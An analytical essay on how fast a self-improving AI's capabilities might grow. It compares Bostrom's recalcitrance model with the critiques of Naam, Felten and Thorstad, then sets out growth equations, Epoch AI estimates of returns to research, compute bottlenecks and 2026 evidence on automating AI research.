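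In Bostrom's first case, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from an AI that devotes its whole intelligence I to improving itself. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I, so intelligence grows exponentially. In the second case, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and a constant outside effort initially doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. The AI's own effort grows until it equals the outside effort, and the total keeps rising. From that crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations and expects physical limits to stop the growth.

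Bostrom expects low recalcitrance mainly because there may be an overhang, a stock of resources that the AI can exploit as soon as it reaches human level. It might read the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks, or run on many more computers. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already. Developers did train language models on much of the internet long before the models could do research, which used up a good part of this overhang. Bostrom had limited his claim to an AI that had not yet absorbed such material. He also allowed that the first human-level system might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which would be hard to scale up cheaply.

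### One disputed curve

Naam's assumption can be put in Bostrom's terms. If reaching intelligence I takes I^p units of work in total, the work needed for the next small gain, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is proportional to I^(p − 1). If optimisation power is proportional to I, dividing it by recalcitrance gives a growth rate proportional to I^(2 − p), as in the cumulative model.

In the Princeton CITP post, the computer scientist Ed Felten supposed that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to log(I). If optimisation power is again proportional to I, recalcitrance must rise as I/log(I), only a little less steeply than in Naam's quadratic case.

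| Position | Recalcitrance | p | Growth of a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, falling case | 1/I | 0* | infinite at a finite date |
| Yudkowsky, from evolution | constant or slowly falling | 1 or slightly less | exponential or faster |
| Bostrom, constant case | constant | 1 | exponential |
| Felten | I/log(I) | slightly below 2 | slightly faster than a straight line |
| Naam, quadratic case | I | 2 | a straight line |

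*Here total work grows with the logarithm of I, so every doubling of intelligence takes the same amount of work.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Naam therefore disagree about the slope of the same curve. Bostrom admits that its shape near human level is "not yet well characterized", but says a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance rises moderately, provided optimisation power grows quickly enough. Naam could accept that claim and dispute only how large a rise counts as moderate.

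### Thorstad and Felten on the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the constant case with what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The post *Why AI may not foom* treats this as an equation for exponential growth. Naam's formula contradicts the thesis, because with p = 2 a designer that is 10% more intelligent produces a successor only about 5% more intelligent.

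Thorstad quotes Chalmers's evidence that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to Turing designing a computer and the average person designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Turing's advantage was in design, and that people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at it. Both objections are sound, and the first is enough to defeat a thesis about what always happens.

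Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance is more damaging. Bostrom took the 18-month doubling from Moore's law and software progress, and assumed that roughly constant effort had produced it. Thorstad denies both that intelligence doubled at that rate and that effort stayed constant. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. The effort behind the doublings also rose steeply. On those facts, recalcitrance was increasing, so the history Bostrom used to support his most explosive case is evidence against it.

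Thorstad and Felten both argue that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. Felten's example is chess, where Elo ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

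The conclusion drawn from the chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill, which is reasonable for chess but does not show which scale suits the ability to design machines. A participant in the reading group raised the same problem by asking whether a computer twice as fast as another is twice as intelligent, or more intelligent by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Baumbart's definition of intelligence as research ability avoids the ambiguity, but it requires evidence from research output, for which chess ratings are at best a loose analogy.

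### Who has to prove what

Felten puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Thorstad agrees, because he considers sustained accelerating growth so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible. That standard is fair for the claim he attacks, which in Chalmers's version has machines ending up as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Accelerating growth would get them there only if recalcitrance stayed low over the whole distance, and a one-off gain from an overhang would not be enough. The claim that a shorter burst will end moderately above human level needs much less evidence, and Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

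Yudkowsky thinks both sides bear the burden of proof. He points out that negating any argument for an intelligence explosion produces an argument against one, which also needs defending. He sees no reason why the difficulty of improving a mind should rise sharply just as AI reaches human level, and anyone who claims that it does should explain why. But Naam's curve has no sudden bend at human level, since with p = 2 it steepens smoothly both below and above that point.

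Naam still needs to support his claim that the hard takeoff is "almost certainly wrong". That requires evidence that p is well above 1 and that the AI's resources will not grow fast enough to compensate, and the chemistry analogy provides neither. Felten doubts Good's "unquestionably", which requires only one plausible model without an explosion, such as his logarithmic case.

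## What measured returns to research show

Naam took his own evidence about self-improvement from companies such as Intel. Large teams of people and computers design Intel's chips, and each new generation of chips gives those teams faster computers and better design software. If such a loop easily led to a hard takeoff, Intel should have had one, but the pace of improvement hardly changed. Thorstad cites a 33-million-fold rise in transistor numbers between 1972 and 2022, which amounts to 25 doublings, or one every two years.

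In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Even with better tools, it took more and more people to keep doubling chip density at the same rate. This looks like the superlinear difficulty Naam describes.

The effort still grew far more slowly than the output, though. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings, and the transistor count doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. With returns that high, progress would have accelerated if the engineers had run on their own chips, as in Yudkowsky's illustration.

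Intel is an imperfect test of automated research because better chips gave its designers only better tools, while the number of designers depended on hiring. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answers a commenter who thought Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asks how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thinks computing power is not these engineers' bottleneck, so faster chips do little to speed up chip design. Intel's history is good evidence that weak feedback does not lead to runaway improvement, but poor evidence about the effects of stronger feedback.

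### The growth equation and Naam's exponent

Charles Jones introduced the equation that economists now use for this problem in 1995. It belongs to what they call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which here means how efficiently AI software uses computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β is above 0 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth of A slows.

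With full automation and a fixed stock of computers, efficiency gains allow more copies of the AI researchers to run, as in Ord's labour explosion, so L becomes proportional to A. The right-hand side is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and the percentage growth rate to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

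Naam's difficulty exponent p corresponds to β when λ = 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation and show that A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, after an allowance for duplicated work. When λ = 1 there is no such allowance, so reaching efficiency A takes total work proportional to A^β. Naam's rule was that reaching intelligence I takes work proportional to I^p, so r is 1/p. In his main case, p = 2, r is 0.5 and doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 1.41.

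Naam's I is the research ability of a mind, while A is the amount of work that software gets out of a computer. A company could make an average AI researcher a thousand times cheaper to run without making it smarter. Estimates of r therefore test Naam's argument only to the extent that many average researchers can do the work of a better one.

### Estimates from existing software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. This works well when both have grown steadily for a long time. Where they had enough data, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI instead fitted a version of the equation that allows for random variation.

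Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, well above the threshold, while the fitted model gives 0.83 for the same data, somewhat below it.

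For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in each field, and combined the two figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. The table also includes their estimate for the productivity of the whole US economy.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Equivalent p (1/r) |
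|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 4.0 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs for problems such as 3-SAT) | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.3 |

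The central estimates for software are all above Naam's 0.5, while the estimate for the economy as a whole is below it. On these figures, p = 2 is too pessimistic for software and too optimistic for research in general. The two branches of AI in the table have central estimates above 1, but both ranges extend below 1, and the range for reinforcement learning includes 0.5.

The data are too weak to support the apparent precision of these estimates. The SAT figure assumes that efficiency doubled every two years, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In the US data, the number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 annual observations provide only about as much information as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out, at the usual significance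 level, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

Deciding whose research to count is just as difficult. Erdil and colleagues cite a critique by Guzey and others, who argued that the results of Bloom's team depend heavily on that choice, especially for Moore's law. The figure of five transistor doublings per doubling of effort also depends on it.

### From past returns to an automated laboratory

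*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, r is above 1, and fully automated research could accelerate through better software alone. The paper relies heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so it is more an argument about what those estimates imply than a source of new evidence.

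Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to correct the computer vision estimate for the conditions of an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of computers. They made five adjustments:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
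| Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy new improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes Naam's 0.5. Their median also depends heavily on the adjustment for improvements after the main training run. Without it, the same steps would give about 0.8. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

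An r of 1.2 would also accelerate progress only mildly. With their median assumptions about duplicated work and the need for computing power, each doubling of efficiency takes about 3% less time than the one before. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows, so the acceleration does not last. They place that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated laboratory. If the limit is 12 orders of magnitude away, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a hundredfold gain, and progress slows from then on.

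Estimating the distance to the limit involves a good deal of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 calculations, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. This leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude. They then add room for AI to learn more efficiently than people do, for example because a human expert spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject.

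Much of the speed in their forecast comes from the initial jump when AI research is automated. They imagine replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does.

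That initial jump matters even if Naam's exponent is right. Suppose r stays at 0.5, software efficiency doubled every three months before automation, and the other median assumptions hold. The first doubling then takes 11 days, and each later one takes 23% longer than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 11 months instead of 30, and by then progress has slowed to its old pace.

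### Whether computing power limits research

Automated AI researchers would need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. If thinking cannot replace experiments, a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) frame the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

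If σ is above 1, labour can substitute well enough that an r above 1 still produces acceleration. If σ is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of the research effort. If that share is a third, the computer vision estimate of 1.44 falls to 0.48, almost exactly Naam's quadratic case. Davidson and Houlden also assume that σ is 1, but their deduction for computing power lowers r by only a quarter.

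If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress however much labour there is. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compared each company's computing power per employee with the relative prices of computing power and labour. When the study measured raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means that labour substitutes easily for computing power.

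They then measured the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

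Both results are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research computing was a third of training computing at every company in every year. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make their estimate for such experiments badly wrong. The raw-computing estimate rests on better data, but if that version of the model were right, accounting for the size of AI models should not have changed the answer so much.

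The frontier version also assumes that experiments must grow along with the company's largest models. A company with a fixed stock of computers could stop enlarging its models, and better software would then reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Limited computing power probably slows automated research, but less than a σ of zero implies.

### Feedback from other research

Better AI software could also speed up the design of chips and other technologies, which would then help software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this network of sectors, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so explosive growth is possible even if r is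 below 1 in software alone.

In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough. Ord's analysis of generation time shows that a literal singularity would need the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, but building a chip factory takes years. The condition for acceleration is more useful because it shows what Naam leaves out of his calculation when he considers a single AI improving itself.

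Nobody has yet measured these combined returns well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback. It also lists measuring the returns to research when inputs and outputs are not growing at steady rates. Full automation would disrupt steady growth, and estimating returns by simply dividing growth rates is least reliable in that case.

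### The evidence from 2026

AI progress has sped up on several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In November, the independent evaluator METR studied OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

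AI also took on more of the research itself. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even if agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.9 times as fast.

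In October, *Decrypt* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contained measurements, but it does not rule out a later change.

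In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better way to train AI. It compared their work with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. These results suggest that AI was still much weaker at finding new ideas than at writing code and running experiments, which are only part of research. The assumption that L is proportional to A, which requires AI to do all of the research, did not yet hold.

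Measuring how much AI helps human researchers is also difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that newer models speed up software developers, whereas early-2025 models slowed down experienced ones, but it warns that the trial method may be unreliable. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about 2x in its own research and about 4x in the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both sources advise great caution about these figures.

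None of this is enough to determine r, which is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input. Suppose that software efficiency used to double once a year and now doubles three times a year. With that same efficiency curve, r is 1 if research input also doubles three times a year, 0.5 if it doubles six times, and 1.5 if it doubles twice. A sudden increase in research labour can also speed up progress for a while when r is well below 1, as in the 11-month example. DeepMind's steady index doesn't determine r either, since steady growth is compatible with any value of r if inputs grow at the matching rate.

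Research inputs rose quickly in 2026, and a count of researchers would miss much of the increase. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Leaving out that AI labour would make r look too high. Pretraining loss falls when developers use more computing power or better data, as well as when they improve algorithms. To estimate r from the recent acceleration, researchers would have to isolate the gains from better algorithms, then count the human work, AI work and experiments that produced them.
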